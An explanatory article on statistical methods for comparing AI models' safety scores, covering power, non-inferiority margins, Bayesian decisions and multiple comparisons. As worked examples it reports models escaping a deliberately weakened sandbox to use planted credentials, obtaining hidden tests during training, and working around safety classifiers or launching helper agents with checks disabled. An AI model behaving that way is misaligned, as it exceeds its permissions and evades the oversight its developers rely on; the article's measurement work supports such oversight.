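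Luettgau and colleagues used a hierarchical model to compare Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on two coding and two reasoning tests of 257 to 3,498 questions each. The model nested each test within its domain and each domain within the AI model. GPT-4o did better on DS-1000, a coding test (95% interval 47% to 53%, against 34% to 40% for Claude), and on BoolQ, a reasoning test (80% to 83%, against 75% to 78%). Ordinary *t*-tests found the same two differences. With so many questions, the hierarchical model had little to correct, and its advantage should be greater when each test is small.

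*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a later comparison of methods that uses the same software, included an agent benchmark with limited data. The hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of extra reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from a method that resamples whole clusters. The paper also notes that AI evaluators still rarely use hierarchical models. One earlier exception is Google's *LearnLM* (2024), a report on AI tutoring, which used them because the same people had rated each system several times.

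In *HiBayES*, Luettgau and colleagues recommend counting two models as equivalent if the narrower of their two 95% intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. This rule is unsafe for safety comparisons because it is easier to satisfy the less a developer tests the new model. Suppose a developer tests the new model on only 50 prompts and finds 3 unsafe answers. With a uniform prior, the new model's interval runs from about 2% to 16% and contains the old model's whole interval from Example B. The rule therefore counts the models as equivalent, although the new one could easily be three times as unsafe.

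### Whether the testing plan matters

Bayesian and frequentist statisticians disagree most deeply about the likelihood principle, which holds that all the information the observed data provide about an unknown rate is in the likelihood function.

A p-value can depend on when the developer planned to stop testing, even if the models' answers are the same. Suppose that two models disagree on 12 prompts, and that only the new model was unsafe on 9 of them. If the developer planned to stop after 12 disagreements, the one-sided p-value is 299/4,096, or 0.073. If the developer planned to stop at the third disagreement in the new model's favor, it is 67/2,048, or 0.033. The p-values differ because they also depend on results that could have occurred under each plan.

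The plan makes no difference to a Bayesian analysis. If *q* is the chance that a disagreement goes against the new model, the likelihood is proportional to *q*⁹(1 − *q*)³ under either plan. The number of times the developer looked at the running score before stopping doesn't matter either.

A Bayesian posterior stays valid when earlier answers guide the sampling, whereas Miller's intervals assume a sample size fixed in advance. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) use the answers so far to choose each new prompt, aiming to reduce uncertainty as fast as possible. On two agent benchmarks, the method needed 43% to 44% fewer answers than even sampling. It hardly helped on 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, because the model behaved the same way on nearly all of them.

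Mayo objects in *Severe Testing* (2025) that ignoring the plan for collecting data makes it too easy to find evidence for a false claim. A researcher who keeps collecting data until a result reaches the 5% level will eventually get one, even if the null hypothesis is true. A Bayesian with a flat prior on the change has the same problem, because the posterior probability then matches the significance level. By choosing when to stop, the researcher can be sure of reporting a low probability for a true hypothesis.

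Mayo makes the same criticism of Bayes factors, but her example relies on choosing the best-fitting alternative after seeing the data. The risk is limited if the analyst fixes the alternative and its prior in advance and the null hypothesis is a single value, such as an even split of disagreements. A theorem Jean Ville proved in 1939 then implies that, if the null is true, the chance of ever reaching a Bayes factor of 10 against it is at most 10%, however often the developer checks the data. Mayo acknowledges a similar limit for two single-value hypotheses but considers that case too narrow to be useful.

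Under the likelihood principle, an analyst can disregard unreported looks at the data, but not unreported data. If a developer runs five tests and publishes only the most flattering one, the likelihood for that test omits the evidence from the other four. A Bayesian who knew about the other tests would have to include them or model how the developer chose which one to publish.

### Can a Bayesian value severe tests?

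Many Bayesians conclude from the likelihood principle that severity is irrelevant. Van Dongen and colleagues instead try to give it a place in Bayesian statistics. Their argument has four steps:

1. Once the data are in, only the likelihoods matter for the strength of the evidence.
2. Severity depends on results that could have occurred but didn't.
3. Severity therefore can't change the strength of the evidence after the test.
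4. A severe test is still worth designing, because it is more likely to produce strong evidence and less likely to produce misleading evidence.

Van Dongen and colleagues call a test severe if its hypotheses make risky, specific predictions that differ clearly from each other. In one of their examples, which compares the success rates of two treatments, a vague hypothesis predicts that one rate is below 50% and the other above it, while a specific one predicts rates of 20% to 30% and 70% to 80%. If the observed rates are 25% and 75%, the specific hypothesis gets a Bayes factor of 4.37 against a model that allows any rates with 4 patients per treatment, while the vague one gets 3.89 with 20 patients per treatment. The specific hypothesis also loses support much faster if the results fall outside its predicted ranges.

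The analyst can then check the design by simulation. In another example, with 36 people per group and a moderate real effect, the chance of misleading evidence for no effect was 9.6% and the chance of an inconclusive result was 55.1%. With 190 per group, the chance of misleading evidence fell to 0.2%.

Mayo rejects the first step, so the third doesn't follow. She holds that how the analyst found a hypothesis affects the evidence for it. If a drug trial finds no benefit overall, someone can search the subgroups until one shows an improvement. The Bayes factor for that subgroup may be high, but the search would probably have found some such subgroup even if the drug did nothing. A safety team could search policy areas in the same way. A Bayesian might answer that a claim found this way deserves a low prior. Mayo replies that the search is at fault even if the claim is plausible.

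Mayo also objects that a Bayes factor can strongly favor a claim that nobody has really tested. Van Dongen and colleagues write that a single white swan is a stringent test of "90% of swans are white" if the alternative is "all swans are black". The Bayes factor is infinite, because a white swan is impossible under the alternative. But as Mayo points out, the observation does little to rule out that 30% or 60% of swans are white. By the same reasoning, one refusal would be overwhelming evidence that a model refuses 90% of harmful requests if the only alternative were that it never refuses.

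Van Dongen and colleagues criticize error statistics using an example of Mayo's. A water plant normally discharges water at about 150 degrees Fahrenheit, and 153 degrees would be an emergency for the ecosystem. The average of 100 readings is 152, with a standard error of 1, so the claim that the true mean is above 153 has a severity of only 0.16. The severity would still be 0.16 if the normal temperature were 100 degrees, even though water 52 degrees hotter than normal would require action.

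Mayo answers that a result 52 standard errors from normal would cast doubt on the thermometers, and that inferring 153 degrees from a reading of 152 would still be a mistake. A reader commenting on Mayo's blog post *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* argues more convincingly that the readings are poor evidence that the temperature is above 153 degrees but excellent evidence of a huge rise, which is reason enough to act.

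Van Dongen and colleagues concede that the severity of a test does not change their assessment of the evidence once the data are in, and that their approach is open to every general objection to Bayesian statistics. Mayo accepts that Bayesians can define severity in their own way, and says that the objection about untested claims applies to Bayes factor tests, not to Bayesian inference in general. She recommends publishing a severity assessment alongside the Bayes factor, and notes that drug regulators already simulate false positive rates for some Bayesian trials.

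That combination suits safety claims because a developer who picks the prompts, the grader and when to stop testing has many chances to favor the new model. A posterior probability is easier to use than a p-value, but readers also need to know how often the developer's whole procedure would have produced an equally reassuring probability for a less safe model.

### Deciding whether to release

The developer in Example B has to release the new model or hold it back, even if the evidence is weak. In decision analysis, the developer chooses the action with the lower expected loss, which is the loss from each possible mistake multiplied by its probability.

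Suppose that releasing a worse model costs 10 units and needlessly delaying one that is no worse costs 1. Let *p* be the probability that the new model is worse. The expected cost is 10*p* for releasing and 1 − *p* for delaying, so delay is the better choice when

10*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/11

The threshold is about 0.09. With *p* = 0.73, the expected loss is 7.3 units from releasing and 0.27 from delaying, so the developer should delay, even though the rise was far from statistically significant.

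With a flat prior and 500 prompts like those in Example B, the new model would need about seven fewer unsafe answers than the old one to pass this rule. A new model exactly as safe as the old one would fail about 91% of the time, because the rule assigns the full loss of 10 units to any rise in the unsafe-answer rate, however small. A more realistic rule would make the loss grow with the size of the rise. If only a rise of more than 3 points counted as a regression, the probability of a regression given the paired result would be about 0.02, and the same losses would favor release.

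Luettgau and colleagues see a similar need for probabilities in safety frameworks that set fixed thresholds for dangerous capabilities. If the threshold is 25% correct answers, a model that scores 24.9% is not meaningfully safer than one that scores 25.1%. A developer could instead act on the probability that the true score is above 25%, and require a lower probability before acting when the danger is greater.

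### Who chooses the costs and the prior?

A developer using these methods can choose numbers that lead to the answer it wants. A delay mostly hurts the developer, while much of the harm from an unsafe release falls on users and the public, so the developer may underestimate how much worse an unsafe release is than a delay. It could also choose a prior under which the new model is probably safer.

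The table shows how much the prior matters in Example B. The last column gives the cost ratio at which delay becomes the better choice.

| Prior for the change in the unsafe rate | Probability that the new model is worse | Delay if a missed regression costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, independent rates | 0.73 | 0.4 times a needless delay |
| Centered on no change, standard deviation 0.5 points | 0.63 | 0.6 times |
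| Centered on a 1-point fall, standard deviation 1 point | 0.42 | 1.4 times |
| Centered on a 1-point fall, standard deviation 0.5 points | 0.07 | 13.5 times |

At a cost ratio of 10, release is the better choice only under the last prior, which amounts to being 98% sure before the evaluation that the new model is safer. A developer might have evidence for that confidence, such as several earlier tests, but would have to present it.

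A release rule that doesn't specify a prior or the relative harm of each error still implies assumptions about both. Suppose a developer releases every new model unless it is significantly worse at the usual two-sided 5% level. With a flat prior, this means delaying only if the probability of a regression is above 0.975. That would be the right policy if a needless delay were 39 times as bad as a missed regression, which few developers would defend in public.

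Gelman and Hennig (2015), in *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics*, argue that analysts should make their choices open to scrutiny instead of debating whether a method is subjective. They recommend justifying each choice with evidence that outsiders can check and showing how results change under reasonable alternatives. They also support what Gelman and coauthors call institutional decision analysis, in which an organization justifies its decisions by clearly stated criteria.

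For a safety comparison, the developer would publish the cost ratio and the prior before the test, then report the result under several priors, including a skeptical one. Publishing the ratio and prior beforehand stops the developer from adjusting them after seeing the scores, though it doesn't make them fair. Outsiders could substitute their own cost ratio.

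## How large a difference a claim needs

In Example B, the better release decision depended on whether every rise in the unsafe rate counted as a regression or only a rise of more than 3 points. A statistical test can't show which definition to use, so the developer has to choose the smallest difference of interest, which is the smallest change in the score that would matter for the decision. The developer should choose it before seeing any data. Whether the test can detect a change of that size depends mostly on the number of prompts.

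### How many prompts a test needs

The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference that a test would detect with a stated power, usually 80%. It is calculated from the standard error of the paired difference. At the 5% level, an observed difference is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were 1.96 standard errors, about half of repeated tests would miss that cut-off. For 80% of them to pass it, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total.

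Miller uses this reasoning to calculate the number of prompts, *n*, needed to detect a difference *δ*:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*ω*² + *σ*²(old)/*K*(old) + *σ*²(new)/*K*(new)) / *δ*²

Here *ω*² measures how much the gap between the two models varies from prompt to prompt, *σ*² is each model's average variance between answers to the same prompt, and *K* is the number of answers per prompt. For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84, which raises the number of prompts by about a third. A developer with a fixed set of prompts can turn the formula round to find the minimum detectable difference:

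*δ* = (1.96 + 0.84) × √((*ω*² + *σ*²(old)/*K*(old) + *σ*²(new)/*K*(new)) / *n*)

With one yes-or-no answer per prompt, the three variances add up to almost exactly the share of prompts on which the models disagree. In Example A that share is 28/500, or 0.056, so the minimum detectable difference is 2.80 × √(0.056/500), or about 3 percentage points. Because *δ* is squared in the first formula, detecting a difference half as large requires four times as many prompts.

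| True difference | Prompts needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 3 points | 490 |
| 2 points | 1,100 |
| 1 point | 4,400 |
| 0.5 points | 17,600 |
| 0.1 points | 440,000 |

In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and he concludes that new evaluations should have at least 1,000. Example A needs only half as many for the same difference because both models answer most of the prompts safely, which leaves less variance. But a 3-point fall would halve the unsafe rate, from 6% to 3%. Safety teams usually care about smaller changes than that, so 1,000 questions is too few for many of their tests.

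Asking each prompt several times can make much smaller differences detectable. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable difference from about 13 points to about 7.5. If two-thirds of the variance in Example A came from randomness between answers, ten answers per prompt would lower the minimum detectable difference from 3 points to 1.9. To know that share in advance, the developer needs earlier results with many answers to each prompt. If the prompts share templates, Miller's formulas still work, but the variances must account for the clustering. A design effect of 2 would double every number in the table.

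Miller suggests using the second formula to decide whether a test is worth running. If the smallest difference that matters is 1 point and the test can reliably detect only differences of 3 points or more, the developer should enlarge the test or give up the claim.

### Why significant results from small tests are too large

With 500 prompts, the developer in Example A had a 16% chance of detecting a true fall of 1 point. An observed fall has to be at least 2.1 points to be significant, so if the true fall were 1 point, any significant observed fall would be more than double the true one. This overstatement is the winner's curse, which Rochefort-Maranda raised as an objection to severity.

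In 2014 the statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin proposed calculating how large this problem is. Their exaggeration ratio is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. They also calculate how often a significant estimate has the wrong sign. The results below are for a test with the same standard error as Example A.

| True fall | Chance of a significant result | Average size of significant estimates | Exaggeration ratio | Share in the wrong direction |
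|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 8% | 2.5 points | 5.0 | 10% |
| 1 point | 16% | 2.6 points | 2.6 | 1% |
| 2 points | 48% | 2.9 points | 1.4 | under 0.1% |
| 3 points | 81% | 3.3 points | 1.1 | under 0.1% |

The largest true fall in the table is six times the smallest, but the average significant estimate ranges only from 2.5 to 3.3 points. Someone who hears only about significant results could hardly tell a trivial improvement from a large one.

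Gelman and Carlin insist that the assumed true effect come from outside the test. If the developer instead used the observed fall of 2.4 points, which may already be inflated, the power would appear to be 63% and the exaggeration ratio only 1.3. If the unsafe rate typically moved by half a point between earlier releases, the first row applies. A fall of 2.4 points would then be more likely to come from chance than from a large real improvement, and the developer should expect a good part of it to disappear in a repeat.

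A small test that finds a statistically significant rise in unsafe responses probably overstates the regression, as it would an improvement. This is a reason to test again rather than ignore the result.

### The sandbox scores of Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's test results for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, include one comparison that would need an enormous test and another that needs only a very small one. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. The score was the share of scenarios in which the model used credentials or files that Anthropic had placed outside the sandbox.

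The last column below gives the number of independent scenarios needed per model to distinguish each earlier model's rate from Mythos 5.2's with 80% power, assuming the observed rates are the true rates.

| Model | Rate | Gap to Mythos 5.2 | Scenarios needed per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | | |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 0.2 points | 120,000 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0 points | 1,500 |
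| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 17.9 points | 50 |
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 35.9 points | 20 |

For Mythos 5, the formula gives 16 scenarios, but the normal approximation is inaccurate for so few, and Fisher's exact test needs about 20. For Opus 5.5, a paired comparison would reduce the number of scenarios needed, but only to about 73,000 if the correlation between models is the same as in Example A.

Assuming 1,800 scenarios per model, the scores of Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 differ by about four scenarios. The p-value is 0.73, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.3 points in favor of Mythos 5.2 to 0.9 points in favor of Opus 5.5, so these scores don't justify ranking the two models. A ranking also seems unnecessary, since a true gap of 0.2 points would mean one extra incident in 500 scenarios designed to tempt the model.

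The gap to Sonnet 5.5 is harder to judge. Its p-value would be 0.002 if the scenarios were independent, but they probably aren't. Two weeks after the release, Anthropic published a sandbox test called Siren that closely resembles this one. O’Rahilly and Kaviani write in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (2026) that Anthropic now runs it on new Claude models before deployment. Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) reports that Siren's more than 1,700 scenarios come from 26 sandboxes, or about 65 scenarios each.

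If the test of Mythos 5.2 had the same structure, a correlation of only about 0.02 between results from the same sandbox would be enough to make the gap to Sonnet 5.5 non-significant. But the fall from 39% to 3.1% would still be clearly significant even if all the scenarios in a sandbox gave the same result, leaving only 26 independent observations.

### A test for each claim

An ordinary significance test suits the claim that one model is better than another, but the claims that it is no worse and that the two are the same each need a different test. For all three claims, the null hypothesis should be that the claim is false, so that the developer has to produce evidence for it.

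As before, *d* is the new model's true unsafe rate minus the old model's, and *m* is the margin.

- **Superiority test, for "better".** The null hypothesis is that *d* is zero or more. The developer rejects it if the whole 95% interval for *d* is below zero. The claim "worse" uses the same test in the other direction.
- **Non-inferiority test, for "no worse".** The null hypothesis is that *d* is *m* or more. The developer rejects it if the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval is below *m*.
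- **Equivalence test, for "the same".** The null hypothesis is that *d* is at least *m* in one direction or the other. The developer runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a rise of *m* and one against a fall of *m*, and has to pass both. This is the same as checking that the 90% interval lies entirely between −*m* and *m*.

Donald Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration, set out the two one-sided tests in 1987 to show that two versions of a drug reach the bloodstream in similar amounts. In AI safety, for example, *Safety Under Scaffolding* uses an equivalence margin of 2 points.

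The next table applies all four claims to the two examples, with a margin of 2 points.

| Claim | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Passes: −4.5 to −0.3 points | Fails: −1.3 to +2.9 points |
| Worse | Fails | Fails |
| No worse | Passes: upper limit −0.7 points | Fails: upper limit +2.5 points |
| The same | Fails: −4.1 to −0.7 points | Fails: −0.9 to +2.5 points |

Example B supports none of the four claims. Its upper limit of 2.5 points, which matches the severity calculation, is above the margin. The new model would have passed with a margin of 3 points, so the developer has to set the margin before seeing the scores.

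When Anthropic describes a difference as "within the margin of error", it is usually reporting a failed superiority test. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, 2026, Anthropic describes the model's election integrity results as slightly lower than Opus 5's "but within the margin of error". A smaller test has a wider margin of error, so a difference is more likely to fall within it. A non-inferiority test requires enough data to rule out a meaningful decline, so a developer who tests too little will usually fail it.

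How many prompts would Example B have needed? For a non-inferiority test, 1.645 replaces 1.96 because the test is one-sided, and the distance from the true change to the margin replaces *δ*:

*n* = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 0.056 / (*m* − *d*)²

If the two models are equally safe and the margin is 1 point, the developer would need about 3,460 prompts for an 80% chance of passing. Drug regulators usually require a 2.5% one-sided level, which would raise that to about 4,400.

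The number of prompts needed depends heavily on the true difference. If the new model were half a point safer, about 1,540 prompts would be enough. If it were half a point less safe, which is still inside the margin, the developer would need almost 14,000. A developer that expects an improvement can therefore show "no worse" with fairly few prompts, but one that expects a small regression will usually need many more.

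Showing equivalence takes more data than showing non-inferiority because the result has to stay within two limits instead of one. With a 1-point margin and equally safe models, it takes about 4,800 prompts. Given how often the models in Example B disagreed, its 500 prompts could not have shown equivalence within 1 point whatever the scores had been, because the 90% interval was about 3.5 points wide and the limits were only 2 points apart. Developers don't need to show equivalence for most releases, because a large fall in the unsafe rate is a concern only if it comes with refusals of harmless requests, which a different test would measure.

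A poor test can also make non-inferiority easier to show. If the grader misses half of all unsafe answers from both models, a true rise of 2 points appears as a rise of 1. Prompts that both models always refuse shrink the measured difference too. These faults help the developer in a non-inferiority test, though they mostly hurt the developer in a superiority test by hiding improvements. One safeguard is to run a third model known to be less safe and confirm that the test detects the difference.

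### Absolute and relative margins

A margin of 1 percentage point is strict when the unsafe rate on a test is 30%, but almost meaningless when it is 0.1%.

Anthropic's September card for Mythos 5.1 has an example of each kind. While training its models on coding tasks, Anthropic checked how often they obtained answers or hidden tests from outside the task's materials. On the tasks that Mythos 5.1 shares with the most recent earlier models, every model attempted this in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes. Cheating that earned a reward was much rarer, at about 0.06% for Mythos 5.1 and between 0.12% and 0.44% for the earlier models.

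The rate of rewarded cheating fell by at most 0.38 percentage points, which is a small absolute change but a relative fall of between half and six-sevenths, though Anthropic cautions that the models trained on different mixes of tasks. If the next model were allowed a 1-point rise, its rate could reach almost 18 times that of Mythos 5.1 and still count as "no worse". For attempts, however, a relative margin would be too loose, because a 25% increase on a rate of 24% is a rise of 6 points.

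A relative margin is usually the better choice for rare failures, but it requires many prompts. Detecting a doubling of a low rate *p* with 80% power takes about 24/*p* independent prompts per model, or roughly 600 if the rate is 4% and 39,000 if it is 0.06%. The test needs enough prompts that the old model is expected to fail about 24 times. If the old model fails only twice, the test can't reliably detect a doubling, however many prompts it has.

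A margin is even harder to set for the average scores from an AI-graded audit. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 1, Anthropic's audit, with about 4,100 investigations per model, could detect a difference of about 0.06 on a scale up to 10. Anthropic doesn't define how large a change would matter. The average could rise by 0.06 because every conversation got very slightly worse, or because 6 in 1,000 went from the best possible score to the worst. A developer could set a clearer margin by counting the conversations above a certain score.

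### Deployment, harm and the cost of a failure

Smaller rises matter more when more people use a model. Suppose a product receives 10 million harmful requests a month and its developer would accept at most 10,000 more unsafe answers in that time. The margin is then 10,000 divided by 10 million, or 0.1 percentage points. A non-inferiority test with this margin would need about 346,000 prompts if the models disagreed as often as those in Example B.

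Few developers will run a test that size with human-written prompts. A developer with a very small margin can repeat prompts to reduce the disagreement between answers, use automated prompts (which increases clustering), or release the model to a few users first and monitor the results. Monitoring can detect rates too low for most tests to measure. In the September card, Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or launching helper agents with those checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, or 100 per million.

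The calculation above assumes that the test prompts are similar enough to real harmful requests that a 0.1-point rise on the test means a 0.1-point rise in real use. This often isn't true. Infobae notes that Anthropic doesn't regard Siren's rates as estimates of how often models escape in real use. A relative margin makes more sense for such a test, because a doubling of the rate on the test may at least suggest a doubling in real use.

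The margin should also depend on the harm from each failure. Siren distinguishes three outcomes: the model looks outside the sandbox or tries to reach outside it, it uses what it finds there, or it uses it in a way that no reasonable reading of the scenario allows. For recent Claude models, the first outcome occurred in 21% to 32% of scenarios and the third in 0.6% to 1.6%. A rise of 2 percentage points would be a modest change in the first outcome, but it would more than double the rate of the third for any of these models, and the third is much more worrying behavior.

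A single margin for an overall score can therefore let an improvement in one area hide a regression in another. In conversations with several messages, Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 had improved on biological weapons but regressed on tracking and surveillance and on influence operations. If these changes canceled out, the model would pass an overall non-inferiority test, and the developer would have accepted more help with surveillance without deciding to. Setting a separate margin for each area prevents this, but each area then needs enough prompts of its own.

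A developer may want to accept no increase in the most serious harms, but no test can confirm that there has been none. By the rule of three, even a model with no failures on 3,000 independent prompts could have a true failure rate of 0.1%. Developers therefore have to rely partly on other protections, such as separate classifiers that block dangerous requests, and they should test the whole system as well as the model.

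One method for choosing a margin comes from medicine, but it doesn't transfer well to AI models. The Food and Drug Administration often expects a new drug to keep at least half of the old drug's advantage over a placebo. The nearest thing to a placebo for an AI model is a "helpful-only" version, which has no safety training. Suppose that this version answers 80% of the prompts unsafely and the old model 4%. Safety training has lowered the unsafe rate by 76 percentage points. A new model that kept half of that benefit would have an unsafe rate of 42%, which is far too high to call "no worse" than 4%. A margin of about three-quarters of a point would require the new model to keep 99% of the benefit.

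### Small losses that add up

A margin limits the loss in one release. If the developer always compares each new model with the previous one, five releases with a 1-point margin could raise the unsafe rate from 4% to almost 9% without any model failing the test. Medical statisticians call this problem biocreep in drug trials, where a series of slightly inferior drugs, each tested against the last, can end with one that is no better than a placebo.

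The danger is greatest when developers often release models that are slightly worse than their predecessors. With 3,460 prompts and a 1-point margin, a model that is truly half a point worse passes about 34% of the time. A developer that adjusts a failed model slightly and tests it again will pass more often.

This could have happened with Anthropic's harmful-request scores. Without a system prompt, the unsafe rate was 2.91% for Mythos 5, 3.66% for Opus 5 and 5.33% for Fable 5.1. Both steps would have passed under a rule that accepted any observed rise of less than 2 points, although together they add up to 2.4 points. These scores don't prove a steady decline in safety, because Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 belong to different model classes and Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5 with the instructions used on claude.ai. Still, comparing Fable 5.1 only with Opus 5 would have missed almost a third of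 the rise since Mythos 5.

The simplest protection is a fixed reference model. The developer compares each release with both its predecessor and the reference, and sets a margin for the total change across the series. The developer has to keep the reference model available for retesting, because old scores are of little use once the prompts or the grader change.

### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

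The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is part of a voluntary code that developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can follow to comply with the European Union's AI Act. Developers who sign it normally have to send regulators an updated safety report on their most capable models at least every six months. They don't have to do this for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model for each serious risk they have identified.

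An appendix, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines the term with three conditions:

1. The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
2. Its scores on relevant benchmarks are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error".
3. No known difference in the models' capabilities, tendencies or safeguards could be expected to increase the risk materially.

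The benchmarks in the second condition measure capabilities, such as knowledge useful for a cyberattack, rather than unsafe rates. Lower scores count as safer because a less capable model can do less damage. Only the third condition covers a model's willingness to misbehave, and it refers to known differences. A developer that has never compared two models' unsafe rates knows of no difference between them, so developers that have tested least can meet this condition most easily.

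The phrase "within a negligible margin of error" can be read in two ways, and the code gives no number for either. Suppose the reference model scores 40% on a 200-question benchmark and the new model scores 42%. If the two results are independent, the 95% margin of error for the difference is about 9.6 points. On a loose reading, the difference only has to be smaller than the margin of error, so the new model qualifies, but so would a model that scored 49%. On a strict reading, the margin of error itself has to be negligible. Reducing it to 1 point would take more than 18,000 questions, which is hard to reconcile with the "light-weight" benchmarks specified in the code.

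A later sentence in the code supports something close to the strict reading, because it requires developers to include "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and missing information about the reference model. Uncertainty should therefore count against the developer, as it does in a non-inferiority test. In the example, the developer would have to treat the new model as possibly 10 points more capable and explain why even that difference would not matter. However, the code lets developers disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially raise the risk, so they have to decide which increases are minor.

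The code does more to prevent small losses from adding up. A reference model must either have completed the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code's safety chapter came out in July 2025, so a model that skipped parts of the assessment because it was "similarly safe" presumably can't become the next reference. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the skipped parts of the assessment. The protection is weaker for models from before July 2025, which can serve as references without the full assessment unless there are reasonable grounds to think their risks unacceptable.

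The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* also requires developers to justify any use of the "similarly safe or safer" status, and to give regulators details of their safety margins and the conditions under which their justification would fail. A developer could meet these requirements with a numerical margin and a non-inferiority test, but the wording does not require this approach.

### Thresholds in company frameworks

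Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks, uses capability thresholds. One concerns whether AI has doubled the pace of the company's progress in AI research. The same logic applies to a threshold as to a margin between two models, because a developer that claims to be below the threshold has to rule out being above it.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi cites an estimate that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.88, with a 95% interval of 1.62 to 2.28. When the analysts refitted their model 100 times, 32 of the results were at or above the threshold of 2. The best estimate was below the threshold but the interval extended above it, so the data could not support a confident claim either that the threshold had been reached or that it had not. thezvi believes that it had. The day after the release, Anthropic acknowledged in a financial filing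 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

A framework with a threshold therefore needs a rule for uncertain results. The rule could require action when the best estimate crosses the threshold, or earlier, when the upper limit of the uncertainty range does. With this estimate, the company could have waited under the first rule but not under the second.

thezvi also complains that Anthropic doesn't make clear what results in biology or cybersecurity would have changed its conclusion. The company's cards do mention a "wider safety margin" for cyber safeguards, but this means that its classifiers block some harmless requests as a precaution. It sets no limit on how far a safety score may worsen from one model to the next. For Example B, such a limit could be a single sentence written before the test: "We will not release the model unless the upper 95% limit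 for the rise in its unsafe rate is below 1 point."

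## Many comparisons at once

The p-value of 0.036 in Example A is not adjusted for any other tests the developer ran. A system card may report 40 safety measures and compare the new model with three earlier ones on each, which makes 120 comparisons. At the 5% level, about six of them would be significant on average even if all four models were equally safe on every measure.

Suppose a developer runs 20 independent tests and none of the true rates has changed. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly showing no significant change, so the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Half of all false positives look like improvements, so the chance of at least one false improvement is about 40%.

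The comparisons in a system card are rarely independent. If the new model gets an unlucky score on one test, it will look worse than all three earlier models at once. The average number of false positives is still six, but they come in bunches, so some cards will have none and others a dozen.

### Two ways to count the errors

A family is a set of tests that an analyst considers together. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in the family. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant, with the share counted as zero if nothing is significant.

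If a card has 60 significant results and 3 of them are false, 5% of the findings are wrong. Controlling the family-wise error rate aims to avoid even one false result across all the comparisons, while controlling the false discovery rate allows a few in a long list of correct findings.

### Three corrections on ten p-values

Suppose the developer compares the new model with the old one on ten measures, including Examples A and B. The table lists the p-values from smallest to largest, with each method's cut-off for an overall error rate of 5%.

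| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.005, significant | 0.0050, significant | 0.005, significant |
| 0.0053 | 0.005 | 0.0056, significant | 0.010, significant |
| 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015, significant |
| 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020, significant |
| 0.036 (Example A) | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 0.11 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.013 | 0.035 |
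| 0.40 | 0.005 | 0.017 | 0.040 |
| 0.57 (Example B) | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.045 |
| 0.80 | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| **Significant results** | **1** | **2** | **4** |

Without any correction, five results are significant.

The **Bonferroni** correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with ten tests a p-value must be at or below 0.05/10 = 0.005 to count as significant. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so ten tests at 0.005 have a family-wise error rate of at most 5%, however the tests are correlated. The method is named after the Italian mathematician Carlo Emilio Bonferroni, although *Etymologia* (2015) credits it to Olive Jean Dunn.

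**Sture Holm's 1979 method** starts with the smallest p-value and compares it with 0.05/10, then compares the next with 0.05/9, the third with 0.05/8 and so on, stopping at the first failure. Here the second-smallest p-value, 0.0053, passes and the third, 0.012, fails, so two results are significant.

Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's. Suppose six of the ten null hypotheses are true. When the method reaches the first of those six, at most four results have passed, so the cut-off is no higher than 0.05/6. The chance that any of the six true null hypotheses has a p-value that low is at most 5%. Holm's method never gives fewer significant results than Bonferroni's, so Bonferroni's only advantage is simplicity.

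The **Benjamini-Hochberg** procedure (1995) controls the false discovery rate. The cut-off for the *k*-th smallest p-value is *k* × 0.05/10. The analyst finds the largest p-value that is at or below its cut-off, then declares that result and every result above it in the table significant. Here, that p-value is 0.019.

If all ten null hypotheses were true, a cut-off of 0.019 would produce 0.19 false positives on average. Four results have p-values at or below that cut-off, so the estimated share of false positives among them is 0.19/4, or 4.75%. Raising the cut-off to 0.036 would include Example A, but the estimated share would rise to 0.36/5, or 7.2%. The method's guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation.

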